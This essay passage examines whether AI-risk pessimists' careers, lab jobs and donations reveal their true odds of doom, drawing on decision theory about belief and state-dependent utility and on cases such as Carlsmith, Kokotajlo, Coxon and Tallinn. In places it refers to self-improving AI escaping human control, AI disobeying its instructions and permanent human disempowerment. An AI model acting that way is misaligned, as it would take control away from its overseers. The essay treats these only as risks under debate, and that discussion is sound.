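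Ladish conceded some of this. He said he did not currently know of any outs, though he thought he knew some things they might require and was working on those. But he was more worried about a lack of plans than bad ones. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail. He was confident only that the phrase helped him and people like him.

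### Believing and accepting

Ladish says he focuses his emotions on a glorious future while still facing the grim probabilities. Philosophers have described how someone can act on a claim without believing it, which offers a reply to critics who might think he holds two beliefs at once.

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief, an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a chosen policy of using a claim as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent while believing that he did it. Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) argues that what we accept, unlike what we believe, may reasonably vary with the situation. Someone planning a building project may assume that the costs will reach the top of the estimated range, because running out of money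 would be a disaster. If a friend offers a bet on the final cost, the same person will bet on what they actually expect.

A pessimist can likewise accept while she works that alignment has a solution she could find, since it would be hard to search for one otherwise. When a journalist asks for her odds of success, she can drop that assumption and say 1%. A critic who hears her enthusiastically planning next year's experiments learns what she accepts for the purpose of research, which may be quite different from what she expects to happen.

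Acceptance doesn't explain why the pessimist took up the research, though. The lawyer adopts her premise once she has the case, and she needs some other reason to take it, such as the fee or a belief in fair trials. Likewise, a pessimist has to choose her career based on her actual credences, and the mixture calculation is meant to justify that choice.

Yudkowsky seems to distrust even temporary pretence. He writes that dying with dignity means continuing to live mentally in the world you think is real. Presumably he worries that a premise someone adopts for work can slowly become a belief. If that happened to a researcher who kept quoting her old p(doom) out of habit, the critics would be right that her real odds were lower.

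### Whether the pessimists' projects look like hedges

Hedging should affect which projects pessimists choose. If nearly all the value of their work lies in cases where their pessimistic model is wrong, we would expect them to favour projects that would help in those cases.

MIRI's main technical work doesn't obviously fit this reply. Its 2017 programme tried to replace today's opaque methods. That would be unnecessary if those methods turned out to be fairly easy to make safe, which is one of the likelier ways for the grim model to be wrong. The programme looks more like a long shot for a world in which the grim model is right. In a later discussion of MIRI's strategy, one participant openly preferred such research, asking for directions that seem unlikely to succeed but would "help a lot in mainline reality" (the future that a person's model predicts) if they did. MIRI's leaders may also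 have felt less need to hedge in 2017, since by Bensinger's account Soares had been more hopeful for a time after 2014.

One might also expect a committed hedger to work on mainstream methods such as mechanistic interpretability, which could be enough if alignment is easier than it looks. In 2021 Yudkowsky called Chris Olah, a leading researcher in that area, exceptional for trying to do work that could lead to anything important, but predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". MIRI left this research mostly to others. That is reasonable if plenty of people are already doing it, but then hedging does not explain the work MIRI did instead.

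Some technical researchers do plan the way the reply predicts. Byrnes prepares for brain-like AGI in case language models don't lead to AGI, although he hasn't said that his p(doom) is near 95%. *Possible miracles* lists ways things might turn out well, without expressing much confidence in any of them, and then works backwards to projects that would make each one more likely or help people notice it in time. It recommends the exercise to anyone who thinks humanity may need a miracle.

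The clearest example from the near-certain pessimists themselves is political. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that governments would most likely not prepare in advance at all. In the other conversation that month, he doubted that public fear of AI would buy more than a short delay, and asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end. He turned out to be too pessimistic about the public. MIRI called the wider discussion of extinction that followed ChatGPT's release "a glimmer of hope", and took advantage of the surprise by turning to policy. Yudkowsky had advised people to take advantage of a miracle when one came, but doing so led him and Soares away from technical work, and the critics wanted to know why pessimists keep doing technical work.

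## Whether choices can show what someone believes

Measuring people's beliefs by what they do depends on an assumption that fails badly when one possible outcome is everyone's death. Many economists, like the critics, think actions are the proper measure of belief.

### Recovering a credence from bets

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a simple version of the method in 1937. Someone is offered a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If the most she will pay for it is $30, her credence in rain is 30%. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, notes that this works only for people who are neutral about risk. Someone who hates losing money might put rain at 30% but pay only $20.

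The English philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a way round this in the 1920s. He started with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose she doesn't mind whether she wins a car on heads and a bicycle on tails or the other way round, and likewise for any other pair of prizes. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can now use the coin to measure how much she values things. If she is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed holiday, she values the holiday halfway between the bicycle and the car. Once the observer knows what prizes are worth to her, he can work out her credence in rain from her bets on it.

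In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage managed without the coin. He listed conditions that a person's preferences should meet, such as that someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is $100 should also prefer rain when the prize is a holiday. He proved that anyone who meets them all chooses as if she were calculating

value of an option = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the prize in that outcome)

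with a single set of probabilities. It would seem to follow that an observer who saw enough of a pessimist's choices could calculate her p(doom).

All these methods assume that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever happens. When it isn't, economists call the person's utility state-dependent. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give the example of an umbrella, which someone out for a stroll may want only if it rains. If the prize in a bet is an umbrella, a sensible person might bet on rain even though she thinks it's unlikely.

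### Dollars and yen

Money can cause the same problem, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen next month. A trader has no preference between receiving $100 if the rate is 100 yen and receiving $100 if it is 200 yen. An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate concludes that she thinks the two rates are equally likely.

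But $100 is 10,000 yen if the dollar is weak and 20,000 yen if it is strong. A second economist assumes that a yen is worth the same to her either way. He sees that she is indifferent between getting 10,000 yen if the dollar is weak and 20,000 yen if it is strong, and concludes that she thinks a weak dollar is twice as likely as a strong one, with a probability of two-thirds.

Both economists have watched the same choices, and Savage's theorem gives each of them a "unique" probability. It is unique only once they have decided which currency keeps its value, and no bet the trader accepts or refuses can settle that. In general, an observer can replace any probability p with another probability q and adjust the value u of the prize to compensate:

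p × u = q × (p/q × u)

Choices reveal only the product of how likely a person thinks an outcome is and how much she values a prize in that outcome. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that if the prizes matter to her in every outcome, an observer can pick any probabilities above zero and find values that explain her choices equally well.

### Prizes for the dead

The economist Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in a letter, and Baccelli works through several versions of it. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and nothing will matter to him if she dies. He would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $100 if she dies, so Savage's method gives him a credence of zero in her death. If he would instead enjoy everything half as much without her, the method gives him a credence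 of one-third, though he still thinks the chances are even. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions in both versions, so an observer could not tell from them that the method had got his credence wrong.

Sometimes an observer can tell that Savage's method has failed, because it gives contradictory answers. Karni and Schmeidler describe someone who insures his life and is more cautious about money in the event of his death. He would rather win $100 in an event where he lives, which has a 1 in 20 chance, than in an event where he dies, which has a 1 in 3 chance. If the prize is $25, he prefers the reverse. An observer using Savage's method would conclude from the first choice that he thinks the event where he lives is likelier, and from the second that he thinks it is less likely.

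Extinction raises the same problem as the version in which nothing matters to Mr Smith, but more severely. Life insurance is worth buying because the family is still there to spend the money, whereas AI doom would kill the family and the insurer too. A ticket that pays out on extinction is worthless whether someone puts the odds at 10% or 99%, so an observer learns nothing about their odds from their refusal to buy one. If a catastrophe left some people alive, a prize might keep part of its value, but the observer would have to guess how much.

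### When a person can influence the outcome

Several theorists have argued that observers can separate what people believe from what they value in one case, when people can influence the outcome. At first sight, this case fits alignment researchers well. Economists speak of moral hazard when people can influence an outcome they have insured against or bet on, as when a driver with full insurance takes less care. They usually try to exclude it, but the economist Jacques Drèze realised in the late 1950s that it could help to separate beliefs from values. In 2004 he and Aldo Rustichini wrote that the separation is possible only for outcomes the person can influence.

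Mr Smith's case shows why influence helps. Suppose he is a surgeon who thinks that assisting at his wife's operation would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that each dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. An observer who knows neither his credences nor his values can work them out in two steps.

1. The observer looks for a package of prizes that is worth the same to Mr Smith whether or not he assists. A flat $100 fails, because it is worth more to him if he assists and is therefore likelier to enjoy it fully. A package of $100 if she lives and $200 if she dies passes. It is worth the same to him in both outcomes, so their probabilities don't affect its value.
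2. The observer then offers him a choice between $100 only if she lives and a lottery ticket for the whole package. If he isn't assisting, he is indifferent when the ticket has a 50% chance of winning. That is his credence in her survival. Savage's method would have given two-thirds.

Mr Smith presumably cares far more about his wife than about any of these prizes, so the observer has to keep that out of the comparison. Drèze's solution amounts to offering Mr Smith two coin tosses. In the first, he assists and gets the package on heads, and on tails he neither assists nor gets the package. In the second, he assists without getting the package on heads, and gets the package without assisting on tails. He has a 50% chance of assisting in both, so he is indifferent between them only if the package is worth the same to him whether or not he assists.

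When there are more possible outcomes, a person must be able to influence them in more ways for his choices to show what he believes. Drèze imagines a sailor who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking a crew makes a broken mast less likely but doesn't change the weather, so his choices about the crew can't reveal how likely he thinks a storm is. A weather forecast can help reveal this, because it changes the odds he gives a storm. Drèze admits that many situations, perhaps most, won't provide enough variation of this sort.

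Baccelli proves a general version of the result, which requires that a person be able to bring about at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are outcomes. If there are three outcomes, observing someone make no effort, half an effort and a full effort isn't enough when half the effort has exactly half the effect, because the middle set of probabilities is just the average of the other two. He also has to assume that the value of a prize in a given outcome doesn't depend on what the person did. That could easily be false of a researcher, who might enjoy survival more if she had helped bring it about.

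Baccelli disagrees that influence is the only way to identify beliefs. Some people have a range of probabilities and judge each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. The probabilities they act on then change from option to option, much as if they were influencing the outcome, and an observer can sometimes use this to recover the whole range. But he agrees that the problem remains for someone who has a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility, unless she has some influence. The pessimists' argument, which relies on the difference their work makes, assumes a person of this kind.

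### What a researcher's choices could reveal

Although someone who works to prevent doom is trying to influence the outcome, the critics can't recover her credence in the same way as Mr Smith's. The first step of that method requires a package of prizes that is worth as much to her in doom as in survival, and no such package exists if doom means extinction. Baccelli avoids the problem by assuming that prizes matter in every outcome, and he says that the solutions he examines make little progress without that assumption.

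Two invented researchers, Ann and Beth, illustrate the problem with inferring beliefs from choices. Ann is a near-certain pessimist, but relative to anything she can enjoy today, she values a future in which humanity survives 50 times as much as Beth does. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the figures for the effect of their work are far higher than a real career would justify.

| | Ann | Beth |
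|---|---|---|
| Credence in survival if she does no research | 1% | 50% |
| Credence in survival if she does research | 1.1% | 55% |
| Value of survival to her | 50 | 1 |
| Expected gain from her research | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If Ann also values every prize in a surviving world 50 times as much as Beth does, they will make the same choice about every possible offer, including offers that depend on whether they do the research. Yet Ann's p(doom) is about 99% and Beth's is at most 50%.

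An extremely patient observer could still learn how much each woman thinks her work multiplies the chance of survival, but not what she thinks that chance is. A prize that pays only if humanity survives is worth 10% more to her if she does research than if she doesn't, so her choices would reveal a factor of 1.1. A more realistic effect would be impossible to detect. If a career raised a small chance of survival by one part in a million, a prize she valued at $1,000 would be worth a tenth of a cent more to her.

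To work out her credence, the observer would have to know how much she values money in a surviving future compared with money now. He could ask her. Baccelli argued in 2015 that a complete solution has to use preferences about hypothetical situations as well as actual choices, and some theorists also accept verbal reports as evidence. But critics who turned to conduct because they distrusted pessimists' stated credences would then have to trust what pessimists say about their preferences in order to interpret that conduct.

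A real career provides very little of the evidence the theorems require. An observer sees one choice and doesn't know most of the options the researcher had. He also doesn't see what she would have done if her salary had been different, if she had thought her work more effective, or if someone had offered her a prize that depended on humanity's survival.

Bets are also a less reliable measure of belief when the bettor can influence the outcome. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that offering or making a bet can change how likely the event is. A researcher who stood to win a fortune if humanity survived might work harder. The price she would pay for the bet would then reflect her credence in survival given that she has the bet, which may be higher than her credence without it.

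### Other reasons to do the work

A simpler problem is that people do alignment research for a salary, because the mathematics interests them, because they feel a duty, because their friends do it or because they have always done it. Each of these motives can explain the work, whatever the person's p(doom). Similarly, people don't take a hospice nurse's work as a sign that she secretly expects her patients to recover.

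Religious belief is also hard to infer from behavior. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) warn in *The Economics of Faith* that social rewards can lead people to take part in religious activities more than their beliefs alone would justify. For example, someone may go to church every week out of devotion or for the company.

A researcher's choice to stay or leave is better evidence of her beliefs when her other motives nearly cancel out. Suppose she would value the good her work does at $30,000 a year if she put doom at 90%. If her work shifts the log odds by the same amount at 99%, she would value it at about $3,300. If the pay, the puzzles and her colleagues make research worth $50,000 a year more to her than her next best job, she would stay at either credence, so her choice wouldn't show which one she held. If another job were instead $20,000 a year more attractive apart from its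 effect on doom, she would stay at 90% and leave at 99%. Her decision would then be good evidence, at least to someone who knew all these figures.

Choices can sometimes rule out a motive. Abram Demski kept working without a salary, so he wasn't doing it for the money, and Steven Byrnes gave up more enjoyable work in neuroscience, so he probably didn't switch for pleasure. But a sense of duty could explain both decisions equally well at a p(doom) of 60% or 99%.

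### Whether a credence is a disposition to choose

De Finetti hoped to define a credence by the bets a person would accept. If he was right, a pessimist whose choices never differed from an optimist's could not have a different credence. The philosophers Eriksson and Hájek reject this approach in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who is confident about which mountain stands across a valley but indifferent to everything that might happen to him. He has credences but no preferences, so he has no reason to take one bet over another. They conclude that credence is a basic concept that we should not try to reduce to betting or preference.

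Unlike Eriksson and Hájek's monk, who has degrees of belief but no preferences, a near-certain pessimist wants to survive. But she may be as indifferent as he is to bets on extinction, since no prize would be any use to her afterwards. On their view, she can still be 99% sure that extinction is coming.

Others think that a credence must be connected somehow to choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that if a degree of belief were the intensity of a feeling, it would be a mystery why rational people should act on it or adjust it to the evidence. It favors the view that having a credence is partly being disposed to make certain choices, though it allows that beliefs alone don't determine what anyone does. On this view, a credence of 99% that had no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would be suspect. The critics could use that against someone like Bloom's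 professor, but they would have to consider far more of his choices than whether he keeps his job.

The critics don't need to define belief in terms of behaviour, however. Behaviour can be fallible evidence of belief even if belief is something else entirely, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection, and people rely on such evidence all the time. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes several times a day but wouldn't bet it on fusion, which is enough to show that she is more confident about the brakes.

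Her driving is good evidence that she trusts her brakes, because hardly anyone who wanted to live would drive a car whose brakes they expected to fail, even to get to a job they liked. Alignment research is much weaker evidence of hope, because someone who wants to live but expects to die can still have several good reasons to do the research.

### What an informative test needs

Augenblick and colleagues used choices about money to test people who said the world was about to end. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian network Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. The saved would go to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until its destruction in October. In the two weeks before the date, the economists set up a table outside his Bible study in California and offered his followers either $5 now or a larger sum, up to $500, in four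 weeks. The followers chose in private, and the economists drew lots to decide whose choices they would pay out by cheque. They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when.

The typical Adventist would give up $5 now for $7 in four weeks. Of the 23 followers of Camping in the final sample, 22 preferred $5 now to any later sum below $500, and the other would wait for $200. If they were otherwise as patient as the Adventists and neutral about risk, those 22 thought there was at most a 1.4% chance that money would still be useful to them in a month. On the same assumptions, someone who privately thought there was a 90% chance the world would end would have waited for about $70. The sample was small, and about half of those approached declined to take part. But the result is strong evidence that Camping's followers were sincere, even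 though they were wrong.

Three features made the experiment informative, and a research career lacks all of them or nearly so:

- **The rival credences predict different acts.** Someone at 99% would turn down $100 in a month and someone at 90% would take it. By contrast, someone at 99% and someone at 80% might both do alignment research. Critics who say that a pessimist's real p(doom) is "lower" also need to say how much lower, or there is nothing definite to test.
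- **Other motives are weak.** The followers chose in private, so they had little to gain from impressing anyone, and the Adventists' answers gave a measure of ordinary impatience. A researcher's salary, friends and reputation all depend on her choice of work.
- **The payoff arrives before doom would.** A believer could spend the $5 before 21 May. A prize that arrives only after extinction can't tempt anyone, whatever they believe. A researcher's salary does arrive in time, but she would be paid it at any p(doom).

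The design would be harder to use for AI, because few pessimists name a date. Suppose participants expect doom within 20 years if it comes at all. At 5% interest, someone who saw no risk of doom would accept about $13 in 20 years in place of $5 today. Someone who put doom at 90% would want about $133, and someone who put it at 99% would want about $1,330. These answers differ enough to tell the beliefs apart, provided that participants trust the economists to pay in 20 years.

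State-dependent utility could still spoil the test. Many people who worry about AI also think that if humanity survives it, everyone will be enormously rich. If a dollar in that future were worth only a tenth as much to them as it otherwise would be, someone who put doom at 90% would hold out for $1,330, just as a near-certain pessimist would.

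## Jobs at frontier labs and money for research

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A job at one is probably the hardest career choice for a near-certain pessimist to explain, because the employer is building the technology the pessimist expects to kill everyone. Even a lab's safety researchers are paid from its business, and their work may help it sell the next model.

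### The odds that lab employees state

Few lab employees, if any, publicly put p(doom) at 95% or more. One of the highest figures comes from an anonymous researcher on a major lab's alignment team, in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. The researcher put the odds that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 25%, but the odds that AI permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85%. If permanent disempowerment counts as doom, the researcher's p(doom) is at least 85%.

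Evan Hubinger of Anthropic may once have been almost as pessimistic. A participant in an online discussion recalled that he had put the odds of doom at 80%. The figure of over 10% that he gave in September 2026 doesn't contradict this, since it is a minimum and covers only the next ten years. NDTV also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low, so he can study them every day without thinking that he is in immediate danger. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

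A small increase in the log odds of survival is worth about half as much at a p(doom) of 85% as at even odds, and only 2% as much at 99.5%. The anonymous researcher therefore doesn't need to be secretly more optimistic to justify the job, but we can infer little from this case about what someone at 99.5% would do. People that pessimistic may refuse to work at a lab, or they may take the job and not disclose their estimate.

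### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The most detailed account of joining a lab despite serious fears comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. Someone who was nearly certain would probably have chosen a stronger phrase, though "double-digit" could mean 95%.

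He joined Anthropic even though he thinks that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try it with today's knowledge. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Working through the details had made him more pessimistic.

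His main reason was that it might be the best way for him to help. He thought his background suited the work, and he wanted a closer look at the companies he had been writing about. He also judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. A frontier lab can study the newest models, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour and give governments credible evidence of danger. But he was wary of expecting Anthropic to do these things when they would badly hurt its business.

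Carlsmith also takes seriously an objection to the role itself, which is that better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He replies that a system could do great harm while obeying badly chosen instructions, and that the content of the instructions may affect how reliably a system follows them.

One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of straining to defend a job that he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The first reader was accusing him of having a bad conscience, which is almost the opposite of secret optimism, because he would have had much less to feel guilty about if he privately thought doom was very unlikely.

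### Whether it helps to join the more careful lab

Many lab employees defend their jobs by comparing their company with its rivals. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues knew how dangerous the technology was but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan reports that Coxon attributed this to a theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

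Someone might think that humanity has a 50% chance of survival if a careful lab builds superintelligence first, and a 25% chance if a careless one does. They can want the careful lab to win while wishing that nobody were racing. The argument also works, in principle, if the chances are 1% and 0.5%, because the careful lab still doubles the chance of survival.

But a job at the careful lab could also make an international halt less likely, by speeding up the race or by making the lab look safer than it is. A near-certain pessimist has much more to lose from this. Imagine a moderate and a near-certain pessimist who hold the two pairs of figures above. Both see a 10% chance of a halt, which would raise the chance of survival to 95%, and both think that without a halt the two labs are equally likely to win. Each is offered a job that would raise the careful lab's chance of winning from 50% to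 51%. (No real job would do so much, but the comparison would come out the same for a smaller effect.)

For the moderate, the job does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For the near-certain pessimist, the limit is about 0.005 points, some 80 times lower. Near-certainty is therefore a strong reason to stay out of the labs and campaign for a halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares now do. A lab employee who really put doom at 99% would have to think that her job had almost no effect on the chance of a halt, or improved it.

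Carlsmith believes it can improve. Many of the useful things a lab can do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, would make restraint easier. Lab employees have also pressed for restraint. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

### How much influence an employee has

A critic who advises software engineers against these jobs doubts that newcomers would have any such influence. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new employee who plans to sound the alarm may never see the evidence. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so they might wait too long or speak up over something that politicians don't find alarming.

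The same critic argues that much safety research ends up benefiting the labs' products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a major breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. The critic admits that labs have also produced landmark safety research, and would welcome more if it did not come with so much work on making AI more powerful.

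A defender of lab jobs replies that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work at the labs, the main effect will be to fill the labs with people who don't fear it, and any delay from the lost talent will be a smaller effect. This is a reasonable point about hiring, but it supports taking these jobs only if the worried employees stay and have some say. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left in the past several months.

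It is easier to argue that someone has influence when they hold a senior position. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios quotes him as expecting that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". A director who believes that has an obvious reason to want a vote on what the company builds. His warning is conditional, so we can't infer his overall p(doom) from it.

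### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's critics made a harsher case against it just before its shares began trading in November 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using safety to court investors and staff while weakening its own pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Soares signed it as president of MIRI.

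The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the centre's more specific charges, including that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, and that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views need not agree on how likely doom is, since their complaint is about how the company behaves. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said they are united by alarm at a company that has come to see its own dominance as "the greater good". On that view, Anthropic's leaders may well believe their own warnings, and that belief is part of the problem.

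In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes an even harsher judgement from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. That answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of racing, since a company can compete on safety and still speed up its rivals.

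According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said of Coxon's warning that he agreed "much more than I disagree", and then published a plan to keep building. Axios gives his odds of things going "really, really badly" as 25%. A man with those odds and great faith in his own company could sincerely agree with the warning and keep building.

### Pay and equity

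Lab jobs are weak evidence of what people believe because they offer so much besides a chance to affect the future. A researcher gets a high salary, colleagues she admires, access to the newest models, and equity (shares or rights to shares in the company). Equity usually vests over time, so an employee who leaves early loses some of it. Anthropic closed its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan reports that it has since fallen towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, one millionth of the company is worth $1 million.

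Equity can worry people even after they leave a lab. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up shares, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. He suspected most former colleagues don't dwell on theirs. But people can be slow to notice that money is influencing them.

Carlsmith tried to limit the influence in advance by planning to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. He admitted that some risk to his judgement remained. One reader asked why he would take equity at all, arguing that someone whose job includes judging Claude's design should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe.

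Equity gives employees a reason to stay at any p(doom), so staying reveals little. A willingness to give it up, as Kokotajlo showed, is more informative. TIME reports that he joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned two years later, refusing to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. The refusal put at risk about $2 million of equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

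Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly and wanted to remain free to criticise the company. OpenAI later said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. His willingness to lose the equity is therefore good evidence that he was worried, though it is harder to say how worried. A participant in an online discussion recalled that Kokotajlo's p(doom) had earlier been 65%, which is high but well short of 95%, and thought it had since gone up. Kokotajlo also worked on governance, which is not technical work.

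The same sacrifice also matters less to someone who expects to die soon. Suppose a person would spend $2 million evenly over 40 years, and that doom, if it happens, will happen in five years. The table shows how much of the money they can expect to live to spend.

| P(doom) | Expected spending lost by giving up $2 million |
|---|---|
| 20% | $1,650,000 |
| 65% | $860,000 |
| 90% | $425,000 |
| 99% | $270,000 |

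The money is therefore worth about six times as much to someone with a p(doom) of 20% as to someone at 99%. This makes giving it up easier to explain in someone who thinks doom is likely. But its value at 90% is too close to its value at 99% for an observer to tell which figure the person holds, especially without knowing how much they value the freedom to speak.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a similar case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. If money had been his main concern, he could have waited. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which made his warning more believable. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but criticised OpenAI too.

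Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but "could" is compatible with a probability of 10% or 90%. Before he left, he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, not on safety. Someone who fears AI has good reason to stop making it more powerful at almost any p(doom), so we can't infer from his departure when a pessimist should stop trying to make it safe.

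### Conditions for leaving

A promise made before starting a job can also be good evidence, because salary and friendships have had less time to affect the person's judgement. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has described writing down several conditions for quitting, some before starting and others as new issues arose. The employee would quit if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more dangerous, or if the trust that helps choose its board were abolished without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

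Another participant in the discussion found the first condition hard to apply. Anthropic had by then revised the policy, and the participant asked what would count as a violation if a company could rewrite its promises whenever they became too burdensome. This is a good objection, because a condition tests belief only if outsiders can tell when it has been met, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "severe" or "wilful".

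Carlsmith also gave conditions for leaving. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted, and he hoped that if he decided joining had been a mistake, he would admit it and go. He thought that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. These conditions are sensible, but an employee could stay or leave under them without changing her p(doom). A stricter condition might specify a dangerous ability in a model, a date by which the company must have shown that it can control that ability, and the job she would take if the company failed. Her response would then reveal more about how seriously she took the danger, though not her exact p(doom).

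### Why money is a cleaner test

A donor who is nearly certain of doom has fewer reasons than an employee to stick with technical research. A mathematician who thinks a treaty is humanity's best hope may still do more good in research, because that is her comparative advantage. But a donor can move money between alignment research, a campaign for a treaty and malaria nets with almost no loss. Donors also don't depend on their gifts for a salary or interesting work.

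If someone says that technical research is nearly hopeless and then spends most of their money on it, we should suspect that they have more hope for it than they admit. But a donor can consistently fund both research and a cause they think is more useful. Suppose a donor has $30 million and thinks campaigning is twice as useful as research when both have the same budget. Suppose too that each has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling its budget only doubles the good it does. The best split is then $24 million for campaigning and $6 million, a fifth of the money, for research.

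If research and policy work each slightly raise the same odds of survival, a donor's split between them depends on how much the donor expects each to help, not on p(doom). The same is true of the mathematician's choice between the two. The choice between funding AI work and malaria nets is more relevant to p(doom), but it also depends on how much the donor cares about future generations.

Donors may also spread their money as a hedge, putting most of it into campaigning for a treaty and a little into a method that would work only if alignment is easier than they think. A small grant to an unlikely project is therefore weak evidence of optimism. Spending nearly everything on technical research would be much stronger evidence, because a donor who thought campaigning was the better hope could have funded that instead.

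Quick giving is better evidence of when a donor expects the decisive moment than of how they expect it to turn out. Someone who expects doom in ten years should spend quickly, but so should anyone who thinks the next ten years will decide whether humanity survives. Money meant to prevent a catastrophe has to arrive before it, whether the catastrophe is 20% or 99% likely.

### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

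Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has both invested in AI companies and paid for efforts to make AI safe. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* reports that he was an early investor in DeepMind, in 2011. A decade later he put $25 million into Anthropic and led the $124 million funding round that helped it get started. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. In 2023 he was among the first to sign its open letter asking labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months.

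Tallinn has called AI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could agree with that ranking, so it doesn't show that Tallinn is a near-certain pessimist. His investments therefore can't show that near-certain pessimists hold lower odds than they state. But they are a test of whether someone with serious fears can consistently own part of a company he thinks might cause the disaster.

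The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the Salon article in 2024, thinks people like Tallinn have done more than anyone to start the race they warn about. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says that the only way to avoid drowning is "to make me captain". Torres also blames Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI, in 2006. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010 and later obtained $1.85 million to start DeepMind from the investor Peter Thiel, another co-founder of the conference.

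Torres could be right about the damage even if the fear is sincere. Torres's explanation is that many of these people expect somebody to build AGI eventually and think they had better do it themselves. Someone completely sincere about the danger could reason that way. Yudkowsky's part in the conference also came many years before the near-certain figures critics now quote, so it is weak evidence of whether he believes them.

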